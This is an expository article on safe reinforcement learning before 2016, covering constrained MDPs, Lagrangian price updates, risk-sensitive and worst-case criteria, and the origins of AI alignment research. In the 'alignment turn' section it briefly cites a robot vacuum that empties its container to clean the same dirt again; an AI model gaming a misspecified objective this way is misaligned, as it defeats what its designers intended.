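# Safe reinforcement learning and machine learning reliability before 2016, and what AI safety research made of them

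## What "safe" meant in machine learning before 2016

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies programs which learn by trial and error and must avoid serious damage, during learning or afterwards. By 2015 it had a name, a long survey in a leading journal, and theory dating back to the 1970s. A looser collection of work on the reliability of learned systems covered control methods that tolerate errors in the engineer's model of a machine, statistical methods for data that change, and the maintenance of prediction systems in daily commercial use. Nearly all of this work predates "AI safety" as the name of a research field, which dates from about 2016. The new field had its roots in arguments about machines far more capable than people, and it is not obvious how much it took from this earlier work.

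### A robot near a staircase

The task of a robot carrying parcels through an office building is usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP). This mathematical model came out of operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics, in the 1950s. An MDP consists of a set of states (where the robot is, whether it holds a parcel), a set of actions (move north, south, east or west), the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward, a single number received after every step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters, such as wheel wear that makes the robot skid.

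A policy is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. Following a policy produces a sequence of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, and the return is their discounted sum,

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a payment of 100 that lies ten steps off counts for about 60 now. Since floors and motors are unpredictable, the same policy gives a different return on each run. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average, $\max_\pi E_\pi[R]$. This is the risk-neutral objective, so called because the average takes no account of how widely the returns spread.

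An example with invented numbers shows what that leaves out. A delivery earns 100 points and each step subtracts 1. The short route takes ten steps and passes the top of a staircase, where the robot skids and falls down the stairs on one trip in a hundred. The owner scores such a trip at −500. The long route takes twenty steps and stays away from the stairs. With $\gamma = 1$, to keep the arithmetic simple, the two routes compare as follows.

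| Route | Chance of a fall | Average return | Worst return | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 in 100 | 84.1 | −500 | about 3,446 |
| Long | none | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The short route has the higher average score, so a robot with the risk-neutral objective takes it and falls down the stairs about once in every hundred deliveries. The learning algorithm is working correctly. The obvious fix is to increase the penalty for falling, and it works here. If the penalty is more than 910 points, the long route has the higher average. But this threshold depends on the chance of a skid. If that chance were one in a thousand, the penalty would have to exceed 9,910 points. Whoever sets the penalty therefore needs to know the risk already, and much of the older literature consists of ways to avoid having to guess it.

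A learner usually does not know the risk, because it starts without the transition probabilities and must learn them by trial and error. The simplest exploration rule is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with some small probability $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and one of the four directions leads down the stairs, each step beside the staircase carries a 2.5 per cent chance of a fall from random exploration alone. Over ten such steps, the chance is about 22 per cent.

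A program can also behave unsafely during training and still learn the best behavior in the end. In a standard classroom exercise, a program moves through a grid with a cliff along one edge. The reward is −1 for each step and −100 for a fall, and each fall sends the program back to the start. One algorithm, Q-learning, estimates the value of each action assuming that the best actions will follow. It learns the shortest path, right along the edge, but keeps falling off because one action in ten is still random. A related algorithm, Sarsa, includes the random actions in its estimates, so it learns a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward during training. Once the designer phases out the random actions, both algorithms end up on the edge path.

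### Training and use

Engineers can protect the robot by training it in a simulator, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) pointed out that heavy optimization in simulation tends to exploit the simulator's simplifications, so settings learned there often fail on the real machine. If the simulated floor is never wet, for example, the learned policy can take the corner by the stairs at full speed when the real floor is wet.

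The gap also exists for systems that only predict. Suppose the robot's camera software learned to recognize stairs from training data of ten thousand labelled photographs of one building, and its accuracy has been measured only on that building. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose rules of thumb, learned on a factory floor, may not be safe enough for an office. Statisticians call any difference between the training data and the data encountered in use dataset shift. It includes covariate shift, where the inputs change in frequency (more glass staircases) but their relation to the right answer stays the same, and concept drift, where that relation changes over time. With either kind of shift, a robot that respected every limit in training can still break those limits in use.

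### The 2015 definition and its two halves

García and Fernández, computer scientists at the Universidad Carlos III in Madrid, gave the subfield the definition that later reviews start from. They defined safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximize the expected return in problems where it is important to ensure reasonable performance "and/or respect safety constraints during the learning and/or deployment processes". The two uses of "and/or" make the definition broad. It includes methods that damage many simulated robots during training but produce a cautious policy, as well as methods that break nothing during training but guarantee little afterwards. The definition does not quite fit their own survey, since many of the methods covered there replace the expected return with a different objective.

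The definition also did not settle the meaning of "safe". *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) still listed five definitions, two of them from a dictionary and an online encyclopedia. The other three were technical. Hans and colleagues had people label states as safe or unsafe, and counted a learner as safe if it never entered an unsafe state. Moldovan and Abbeel required that the learner can always get back to where it has been, so that no error is final. The delivery robot at the foot of the stairs fails this test even if it lands undamaged. The last definition demands much more, counting an agent as safe only if it acts, reasons and generalizes as people want it to.

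García and Fernández sorted the methods by what the designer changes. One half of their taxonomy changes the objective.

Under a worst-case criterion, the designer compares policies by their worst outcome. The robot takes the long route because that route's worst outcome is 80, while the other route's is −500. A second version, for designers who don't trust their model of the building, takes the worst case over a set of possible transition probabilities. The usual objection is that the worst case may never happen. If the long route also had a one-in-a-billion chance of an equally bad fall, the first version would rate the two routes the same.

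A risk-sensitive criterion trades the average against some measure of risk, for instance by subtracting $\beta$ times the variance from the average. In the example, the long route scores higher when $\beta$ exceeds about 0.0012. Variance is a crude measure of risk because it penalizes outcomes far above the average as heavily as those equally far below it.

A constrained criterion keeps the average return as the goal but adds a limit, such as at most one fall in a thousand trips, which rules out always taking the short route. The designer no longer has to decide how many parcels a fall is worth, but does have to choose the limit, and García and Fernández counted that choice among the method's main drawbacks. Even so, this became the usual formulation, and Gu and colleagues describe safe reinforcement learning as most often modelled by a constrained MDP. A last, mixed group of objectives uses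 measures from finance, such as value at risk.

Variance and worst-case criteria can miss a harm that the reward does not reflect. García and Fernández reproduced a small grid problem from Geibel and Wysotzki in which the learner earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, slips in a wrong direction 21 per cent of the time, and ends its run without penalty if it enters an "error state". Heading straight for the error states produces no more variance than heading straight for the goals, and every policy has the same worst return, so neither criterion can distinguish the dangerous policies from the others. Geibel and Wysotzki instead measured the probability of ending in an error state and included it in the objective, which requires someone to specify the error states beforehand.

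The other half of the taxonomy leaves the objective alone and changes how the learner explores. Some methods bring in outside knowledge. An engineer can start the learner off with a tolerable policy, derive a policy from recorded demonstrations, or have a teacher step in when asked or when the teacher sees trouble coming. Other methods have the learner estimate the risk of each action and avoid the risky ones. García and Fernández preferred outside knowledge because a learner that relies only on its own experience must visit a bad state before it can mark it as bad. Learned risk estimates have the same problem, since they protect the robot only once they are accurate, and it may have fallen down the stairs several times by then. A good starting policy is not enough either, because the exploration that follows can still lead to a bad state.

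The line between the two halves is blurred, as García and Fernández acknowledged, because changing the objective also changes where the learner goes. The halves differed more sharply in the problems their methods had handled. Of the thirty entries in the survey's comparison, nine had handled large or continuous sets of both states and actions, as most real robots require. Only one of those nine was among the ten entries that change the objective, so the side of the field with the most developed mathematics had mostly been tried on small problems.

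### Who did the work, and why

These methods came from researchers with different concerns, who often published in different journals. Operations researchers wanted to make good decisions under uncertainty and with limited resources. Their work includes Howard and Matheson's risk-sensitive MDPs of 1972, and the survey's standard example is a firm that gives up some expected profit to avoid bankruptcy. In 2010, Abe and colleagues described a constrained reinforcement learning system that the New York State Department of Taxation and Finance was using to collect overdue taxes, with such mundane constraints as legal rules, business rules and the size of the staff.

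Control engineers had to keep physical plants stable, knowing that their equations for those plants were slightly wrong. Roboticists had expensive hardware to protect, and in their favourite test, hovering a helicopter, random exploration leads to a crash. Statisticians had long dealt with unrepresentative samples, and machine learning researchers inherited the problem when they applied models to new data. Search and advertising companies worried about maintenance, since a model that relies on live data can get worse without anyone changing its code.

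Despite their differences, these groups mostly took the goal as given. Their research started from a reward, a cost or a correct label that someone had already written down.

### The alignment turn

The goal given to a system can itself be wrong. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) explains this in terms of formal verification, the practice of proving that a system meets a specification. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions $\phi$, then behaviour satisfies requirements $\psi$". A verified system can still behave badly because $\phi$ is false in the real world, the problem studied in robust control and in work on dataset shift, or because $\psi$ is the wrong requirement. The paper's example of a wrong requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible,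 which empties its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, including when the stated objective is wrong.

The alignment turn is the period from about 2014 to 2016 in which that problem became a research programme within machine learning. Burden's *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023) dates the change to shortly after the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and describes it as a move from largely theoretical work towards experiments. Before then, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had been trying to work out why mainstream computer scientists engaged so little with the arguments about advanced AI. In 2015 a conference in Puerto Rico brought some of them in, and the research priorities that Russell and colleagues drafted with its participants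 became the basis of an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. The Future of Life Institute's *The AI Wars* (2015) records that 10 million dollars from Elon Musk for safety research and a billion for the launch of OpenAI followed that year. The word "alignment" spread over the same years, though its origin is unclear. A commenter in the online discussion *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* traced it to an essay that Russell published in November 2014, and also found "value alignment" in a rarely cited 2002 conference paper by Shapiro and Shachter. According to a participant in *When was the term AI alignment coined*, Russell denied having coined it. The period ended in June 2016, when researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which stated the concerns as problems for ordinary machine learning.

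When Olah announced that paper for Google, he called most earlier discussion of AI risk "very hypothetical and speculative", but acknowledged that machine learning researchers had "already thought quite a bit about most of these problems". If so, the new safety researchers may have built on that thinking, using its definitions and algorithms and citing it where their arguments depended on it. They may instead have rediscovered it, deriving the same mathematics under new names, or ignored it and worked on other things. The answer can differ for different parts of the older work, and ignoring a method is not a fault if it solves a different problem.

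Several kinds of evidence bear on this. Proofs establish what a method guarantees and under which assumptions, which makes it possible to recognize an old result when it reappears in new terms. Experiments, most of them in simulators, show whether the guarantee holds on a harder task. Field reports from companies describe failures that no theorem covered, usually without a control group. The evidence of influence comes from the founding documents, with their reference lists, and from citation counts. Citation counts cover thousands of papers at once but are easy to overinterpret, since an author can cite a survey in passing without using it, or use constrained optimization every day without citing anyone.

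## Theory of reward under a cost limit: constrained Markov decision processes

Most of the theory behind the constrained criterion comes from operations research of the 1980s and 1990s. It concerns the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), an MDP in which every step produces one or more costs as well as a reward. In the notation that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) use in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, the problem is

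$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, m,$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$, $J_{c_i}(\pi)$ is the expected discounted total of cost $i$, and $d_i$ is the limit that the designer puts on that total. A policy that respects every limit is feasible. For a system that runs indefinitely, averages per step can replace the discounted sums.

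Suppose a robot chooses between two speeds at every step. "Fast" earns 10 points at a cost of 4, "slow" earns 4 points at no cost, and the owner allows an average cost of 1 per step. The robot's situation never changes, so the model has a single state. If the robot goes fast a fraction $p$ of the time, it earns an average of $4 + 6p$ points per step at a cost of $4p$. The cost limit means $p$ can be at most one quarter, so the best policy within the limit earns 5.5 points per step. With thousands of states, the best mixture is no longer obvious, and CMDP theory provides methods for finding it.

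### Queues, calls and contracts

Until about the early 1980s, most research on MDPs concerned dynamic programming, according to Feinberg and Shwartz's *Introduction* to the *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*. Dynamic programming works backwards, choosing in each state the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and future value. It needs a single objective. Under a cost limit, whether the robot may go fast in one state depends on how much cost it incurs in all the others, and the value of the next state doesn't include that information. Researchers who wanted constraints used linear and convex programming instead.

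Many of the problems that led researchers to use constraints came from communication networks. An operator wants to carry as much traffic as possible, but every extra message lengthens the queues. In *Optimal flow control of a class of queueing networks in equilibrium*, Lazar (1983) maximized throughput under a bound on average delay. He found that a "window" rule achieves the maximum, with the sender transmitting until a fixed number of messages are in transit, then waiting. *Optimality Results for a Simple Flow Control Problem* (1987) treats a single queue with a bound on its average length. The best policy is a threshold on the queue, set so that the average length equals the bound. In *Optimal priority assignment with hard constraint*, Nain and Ross (1986) studied several classes of customers competing for one server. They put a hard limit on one class's average queue length and minimized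 a weighted sum of the other classes' average queue lengths.

Eitan Altman, now closely associated with the whole framework, described the commercial setting in a later handbook chapter, *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks*. Telephone, data and television networks had long been separate, and engineers were merging them into single networks whose users had different needs. One such architecture, Asynchronous Transfer Mode, let users contract for guaranteed bounds on delay, loss and throughput, provided their traffic stayed within declared limits. The network then needed a rule for admitting new calls without breaking existing contracts. In the late 1990s, Brown, Tong and Singh used reinforcement learning to find one that maximized revenue subject to the guarantees.

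Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) gathered this work into one theory, in which a single controller with several objectives minimizes one cost while keeping the others below set limits. The book's standard examples are delay, loss and throughput. Physical harm hardly appears in this literature, although Beutler and Ross's *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint* (1985) mentioned limits on the prevalence of system crashes as one reason for studying the problem.

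### A linear program over visits

The main device in Altman's book is a change of variables. Borkar, in the handbook chapter *Convex Analytic Methods in Markov Decision Processes*, traces it to a linear program that Manne wrote for ordinary MDPs. Instead of asking what the policy does in each state, one asks how often the policy visits each pair of state and action. The answer is the occupation measure,

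$$x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\bigl[\,q_0(s,a) + \gamma\, q_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 q_2(s,a) + \dots\bigr],$$

where $q_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the robot is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the values add up to 1. The expected return is then $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, and the same formula with $c_i$ in place of $r$ gives the expected cost. Both are linear in $x$. Neither is linear in the policy, because a change of action in one state also changes how often the robot reaches the others.

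Only some tables of numbers can be occupation measures, since every visit to a state must either start a run there or follow from an earlier visit somewhere. With $\rho(s)$ for the probability of starting in $s$ and $P$ for the transition probabilities, the whole problem becomes

$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c_i(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\,d_i \quad \text{for every } i,$$

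$$\sum_a x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\rho(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,x(s',a') \quad \text{for every } s.$$

This is a linear program, so standard software can find the global optimum for problems of moderate size if $P$ is known. Dividing each $x(s,a)$ by the sum of $x$ over all actions in state $s$ converts the solution back into a policy.

The program also shows why the best policy may have to randomize. The solver can always return a corner of the feasible region, and a corner has at most as many nonzero variables as the program has constraints, here one for each state plus one for each of the $m$ cost limits. Every visited state needs at least one nonzero variable, for the action taken there. That leaves at most $m$ extra, so with a single limit the robot needs to randomize in at most one state. Beutler and Ross reached the same conclusion for long-run averages in a note added to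 their paper in proof. One constraint is enough to require randomization, although Kushwaha and colleagues associate it with multiple constraints. In the speed example, always going slow earns 4, always going fast breaks the limit, and the optimum of 5.5 lies between the two. A policy that looks only at the present state must randomize to reach that optimum, but a robot with a step counter could do equally well on average by going fast on every fourth step.

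*On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that when a limit applies to average cost, the only optimal policy may violate Bellman's principle of optimality, the principle that the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal from whatever state it has reached. Suppose a robot is sent at random, with equal probability, into a hall where no cost can arise or into one where going fast costs 2 per step. An average limit of 1 lets it go fast all the time in the costly hall, because the average across both halls is still only 1. A plan made inside the costly hall under the same limit would not allow this. Constraints on each individual run avoid this problem.

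### The price of a unit of cost

A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ turns the limit into a price. With a single constraint, the Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, maximizing this means solving an ordinary MDP with the penalized reward $r - \lambda c$, which dynamic programming can do. The maximum, $g(\lambda)$, is never below the constrained optimum, because a feasible policy has $J_c(\pi) \le d$, so the second term does not lower its value. The lowest value of $g$ is thus the tightest upper bound this method can give. In the speed example, with averages per step, $g(\lambda) = \max(10 - 4\lambda,\ 4) + \lambda$.

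| Price $\lambda$ | Better speed after the penalty | $g(\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | fast | 10 |
| 1 | fast | 7 |
| 1.5 | either | 5.5 |
| 2 | slow | 6 |
| 3 | slow | 7 |

The minimum is 5.5, at $\lambda = 1.5$, and it equals the constrained optimum. The multiplier also measures how much more reward the owner gets per unit increase in the limit. Raising the limit from 1 to 1.1 lets the robot go fast 27.5 per cent of the time and earn 5.65, an increase of 0.15, or 1.5 times 0.1.

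The table shows why a fixed penalty is a poor replacement for a limit. With a penalty below 1.5 the robot always goes fast, and above 1.5 it always goes slow. At 1.5 every mixture of the two has the same penalized reward, including the infeasible ones, so the limit is still needed to choose among them. Beutler and Ross's existence proof also finds the penalty first and then uses the limit to choose the mixture. They showed that the average cost of the best penalized policy never rises as $\lambda$ increases, found the value of $\lambda$ at which that cost crosses the limit, and mixed the policies on either side with a biased coin so that the average cost met the limit exactly. They warned that simple interpolation does not in general give the coin's bias, because mixing two policies changes which states the system visits.

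The argument needs at least one policy that stays strictly within the limit. If that policy earns $J_0$ and leaves a margin $\zeta$, the multiplier cannot exceed $(J^* - J_0)/\zeta$, where $J^*$ is the constrained optimum. Always going slow earns 4 and leaves a margin of 1, so the bound is $(5.5 - 4)/1 = 1.5$, which here equals the multiplier. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) uses the general version, $\lambda^* \le 1/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$, for rewards between 0 and 1. The multiplier can grow without bound as the margin shrinks, and Beutler and Ross noted cases with no margin in which the Lagrangian method fails.

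The duality gap is zero when the lowest value of $g$ equals the constrained optimum. For finite CMDPs this follows from the linear program, and Altman extended it, under suitable conditions, to models with countably many states, such as queues with no maximum length. The result matters for learning because the constrained problem is not concave in the policy, and such problems can have a gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that there is none for a general class of policies, and that the gap is small for sufficiently rich parametrized policies, such as large neural networks. Finding the multipliers is then a convex problem with one variable per limit. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that constrained learning is no harder than ordinary learning, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the multipliers. This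 is true of the optimal value, but each evaluation of $g$ still requires solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which may be too hard to solve.

The result also depends on a known model or a fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which a transition probability lies between two bounds and the designer plans for the worst case. The duality gap in this example is positive unless the bounds are equal.

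### Learning the price from experience

A learner that does not know the transition probabilities cannot write down the linear program, but it can still adjust the price. After each round it updates

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. Overspending raises the price and an unused allowance lowers it. Because the policy and the price change together, this is a primal-dual method.

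In the speed example, suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0 and $\alpha = 0.2$. The robot goes fast for three rounds. Each one exceeds the cost limit by 3 and so raises $\lambda$ by 0.6, until it reaches 1.8 and going slow becomes better. Each slow round lowers $\lambda$ by 0.2, and at 1.4 going fast is better again. The robot then keeps repeating one fast round and three slow ones. $\lambda$ never settles at 1.5, but over many rounds the average reward and cost approach the optimum of 5.5 points at a cost of 1.

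*An actor-critic algorithm for constrained Markov decision processes* (Borkar, 2005) combined this update with reinforcement learning. In an actor-critic method, a critic estimates how good the current policy is and an actor uses those estimates to improve it. Borkar added the multiplier and analysed the algorithm with multiscale stochastic approximation, the theory of noisy updates that run at different speeds. The critic updates fastest, so the actor uses nearly correct estimates, and the multiplier updates slowest, so the policy is nearly optimal for the multiplier's current value. The envelope theorem, a result from mathematical economics, justifies the multiplier update. It implies that the slope of $g$ at $\lambda$ is $d - J_c(\pi_\lambda)$, where $\pi_\lambda$ is the best policy for that $\lambda$, with no extra term for how $\pi_\lambda$ changes with $\lambda$. The learner can therefore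 use the cost it has just observed to decide whether to raise or lower $\lambda$.

Borkar's algorithm stored a separate entry for every state, which rules out large problems. Bhatnagar (2010), in *An actor–critic algorithm with function approximation*, gave a version that approximates the values instead, for problems with discounted costs and several constraints. Later methods such as Constrained Policy Optimization address the same problem with deep neural networks.

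### What a limit on the average permits

A cost of 4 for each fast step could represent steady wear on the wheels, or a one-in-a-hundred chance of a crash that the owner scores at 400. The expected costs are identical, so the CMDP has the same solution in both cases, but in the second the robot crashes about once every 400 steps. A lower limit makes crashes rarer but does not forbid them. This is a serious problem if a single crash destroys the robot or injures somebody, but it hardly matters for a telephone network, which carries millions of calls and where one lost packet does little harm.

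Network operators also had the advantage of being able to measure the costs. A router can count lost packets and measure delays, and the customer's contract sets the limit. For a robot among people, someone has to decide which contacts count as harm and build a sensor that detects them. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, argue that reinforcement learning needs such a signal, which they call a damage function, in addition to the reward. A multiplier penalizes only what the cost function includes, so the wrong requirement that Russell and colleagues described can occur in $c$ as easily as in $r$. If the cost function is learned from people's judgments, as Safe RLHF does for language models, those judgments still have to be checked.

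Convergence theorems also don't guarantee that the cost limit holds during training. In the example, the robot went fast for the first three rounds, at a total cost of 12 against an allowance of 3. With a smaller step size of $\alpha = 0.02$, the Lagrange multiplier fluctuates less around 1.5, but the robot goes fast for about 25 rounds in a row before the multiplier has risen enough to stop it. According to *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), many algorithms for CMDPs ensure safety only at convergence and may break the limits while they learn.

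### Stricter limits

Engineers already distinguished between averages and peaks. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005) described a radio transmitter that minimizes delay subject to limits on its average and peak power. Safe reinforcement learning took up the distinction more slowly. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways of writing a constraint. An almost-sure constraint requires the total cost to stay within its limit with probability 1, so it holds in every run that can realistically occur. A per-step, or instantaneous, constraint requires the cost at each step to stay within its limit with probability 1. A chance constraint limits the probability of any violation during a run.

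The choice matters a lot even in the speed example. Suppose a run lasts ten steps, with no discounting and a total allowance of 10.

| Constraint | A best policy | Average reward | Runs that cost more than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total cost at most 10 | fast with probability 1/4 at each step | 55 | 47% |
| Total above 10 in at most 5% of runs | ten fast steps in 5% of runs, two in the rest | 54.4 | 5% |
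| Total at most 10 in every run | two fast steps | 52 | none |
| Cost at most 1 at every step | always slow | 40 | none |

The average constraint allows nearly half of all runs to exceed the cost limit. An almost-sure constraint prevents this and lowers reward by only 3 points. The per-step limit lowers reward much more because it prohibits going fast altogether. Under the chance constraint, once a run is going to count as a violation, further cost in that run adds no penalty, so the best policy incurs a cost of 40 in the few bad runs. Measures such as conditional value at risk (CVaR) avoid this by averaging over the bad cases.

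Joint chance constraints are also hard to compute with, and Wachi and colleagues describe a common workaround. The probability of entering an unsafe state at least once is never more than the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. A limit on that expected number therefore also limits the probability, and it fits the linear program. The workaround can be very conservative. If a robot that falls into a pit stays there for 50 steps, a one per cent chance of falling gives an expected 0.5 unsafe steps. A designer who is willing to accept that chance, and so sets the limit at 0.01 steps, makes the constraint fifty times stricter than intended.

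An almost-sure limit on the total needs a policy that remembers what it has spent. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, made the remaining budget $z$ part of the state. It starts at $z_0 = d$ and changes by

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_c},$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. Since costs are never negative, a budget that has fallen below zero cannot recover, and the constraint holds exactly when $z_t \ge 0$ at every step. The designer then replaces the reward by a large penalty whenever the budget is negative, which leaves an ordinary MDP that any reinforcement learning algorithm can attempt. The guarantee is exact only in the limit of an infinite penalty, as *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) notes.

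A constraint that must hold with probability 1 may be impossible to satisfy. If every action carries some small chance of a skid, no policy can rule one out, and the designer has to return to a chance constraint or exclude skids from the model. Castellano and colleagues proved that checking whether an action can be part of a safe run amounts to computing the probability of a forbidden transition. Their algorithm uses a variant of Q-learning to learn which actions are unsafe and then blocks them. As with other learned risk estimates, some damage has to occur before the algorithm can learn this.

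### Keeping the limit while learning

Theorists measure a learner's safety in training by its cumulative violation, the total amount by which its costs exceed the limit over $T$ steps. They report this alongside its regret, the total reward it gives up compared with the best feasible policy. The price update roughly illustrates the usual result. As long as the price $\lambda$ stays above zero, it equals $\alpha$ times the total excess so far, so the excess settles near $\lambda^*/\alpha$. With a step size of about $1/\sqrt{T}$, the excess is about $\lambda^*\sqrt{T}$. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) proves a bound of the same order, up to logarithmic factors, for unknown CMDPs with long-run averages. Under this bound, the violation per step tends to zero, but the total can keep growing.

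A simple remedy is to aim below the limit. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) tightens the constraint by a small margin so that learning errors do not break the true limit. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) treats both a relaxed version that tolerates small violations and a strict one that plans with $b - \Delta$ in place of the true limit $b$. The reward lost is approximately the multiplier times the margin. In the speed example, planning for a limit of 0.9 reduces the average reward from 5.5 to 5.35.

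Theorists were still extending these results in October 2026. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) concerns limits at individual steps, and *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) combines hard constraints with an adversarial environment.

A bound on the total still allows dangerous episodes early in training. Vignola and colleagues therefore required the policy used in every training episode to keep its expected cost below the limit, even though the learner does not yet know how the system behaves. Their method draws many plausible models of the system from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives uncertainty estimates with its predictions, and accepts only policies that satisfy a tightened limit in all of them. If at least one sampled model is close enough to the truth, the policy is also safe on the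 real system. The sampled models become more similar as data accumulate, which lets the learner use more rewarding policies. Vignola and colleagues proved that with high probability every episode meets the limit and that the method finds a nearly optimal policy after finitely many episodes. They also ran it in simulation and on a real robot.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The designer must supply a prior model with a known bound on its error, and at least one starting policy that stays below the limit by some margin in every system the bound allows. Vignola and colleagues consider some knowledge of this kind unavoidable, since nobody can certify a policy as safe on a system they know nothing about.

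The number of sampled models the proof requires also grows exponentially with the number of coordinates in the state. With illustrative values for the other constants and a failure probability of 5 per cent, the formula gives about 3,300 models for two coordinates and about 4 billion for six. Far fewer were enough in the experiments, but the theorem does not cover those smaller samples. The guarantee also bounds only the expected cost of an episode, so a rare crash during training is still possible.

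## Theory of rare bad outcomes: risk-sensitive and worst-case criteria

An objective can discourage rare crashes only if it depends on more than the average return. Suppose policy A returns 10 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05, while policy B always returns 4. A averages 4.5, so it ranks higher under the risk-neutral objective, even though one run in twenty loses 100. From the 1970s on, researchers proposed several criteria under which a cautious decision-maker would choose B. Some suit planning but are hard to optimize by learning from experience, and all of them rank policies oddly in some cases.

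### Exponential utility and variance

In 1972 Howard and Matheson, in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the average return with its certain equivalent, the guaranteed payment that a decision maker would accept in place of the uncertain return. With an exponential utility function it is

$$U_\eta = -\frac{1}{\eta}\log E\bigl[e^{-\eta R}\bigr],$$

where $\eta > 0$ is the degree of risk aversion. (Many papers use the opposite sign, so that negative values mean caution.) The exponential gives large losses more than proportional weight. At $\eta = 0.001$, policy A is worth about 4.20 and still beats B. At $\eta = 0.01$ it is worth only 0.45. The choice flips at about 0.00165. As $\eta$ falls to zero the certain equivalent approaches the average, and as $\eta$ grows it approaches the worst outcome, −100. The right value of $\eta$ depends on the units of reward, so an owner who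 switches from dollars to cents has to divide it by 100.

Exponential utility suits planning because $e^{-\eta(x+y)} = e^{-\eta x}e^{-\eta y}$. Without discounting, the reward already collected multiplies the utility of every option by the same factor, without changing their ranking. This let Howard and Matheson use dynamic programming. They gave one procedure for processes of finite length and another for finding the best stationary policy (one that never changes with time) in processes that run forever.

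For small $\eta$, the certain equivalent is close to $E[R] - \frac{\eta}{2}\mathrm{Var}(R)$. At $\eta = 0.001$, this approximation gives 4.21 for policy A, which is nearly right. At $\eta = 0.01$, it gives 1.63 instead of 0.45, because variance counts gains and losses alike and all of A's large deviations are losses.

Optimizing the average minus $\beta$ times the variance is harder, although it looks simpler. García and Fernández cite a 2011 proof by Mannor and Tsitsiklis that the problem is NP-hard in general, which means that no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P equals NP. Under this criterion, a policy can also score lower than a rival even though it never returns less. For example, a policy that returns 4 in nineteen runs out of twenty and 104 in the other averages 9, with a variance of 475. At $\beta = 0.02$ it scores −0.5, while B, which always returns 4, scores 4.

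Castro and colleagues (2012) compared variance criteria on a simulated investment problem in which one asset was hard to sell and might default. Maximizing the average return produced a risky policy with a high gain, and capping the variance produced a more cautious one. They also tried maximizing the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its standard deviation. The resulting policy almost never bought the risky asset, and they suggested that other risk measures might be more prudent.

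### The worst case

Most reinforcement learning researchers had not addressed risk when Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed judging a policy by its worst possible return. One of Heger's examples shows the appeal by comparing two policies that receive the same later reward. Before that reward, one policy returns 310 every time, while the other averages 311 but can return as little as 44.

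Heger's learning rule, $\hat Q$-learning, replaces the averaging in Q-learning with a minimum:

$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min\Bigl(\hat Q(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')\Bigr).$$

The estimates start high and can only fall. If policy A is a single action, its estimate drops to 10 after an ordinary run and to −100 after the first loss, where it stays. The learner does not need to know any probabilities, but it rates A above B until it has incurred the loss once. The chance that this has happened does not exceed one half until the 14th try.

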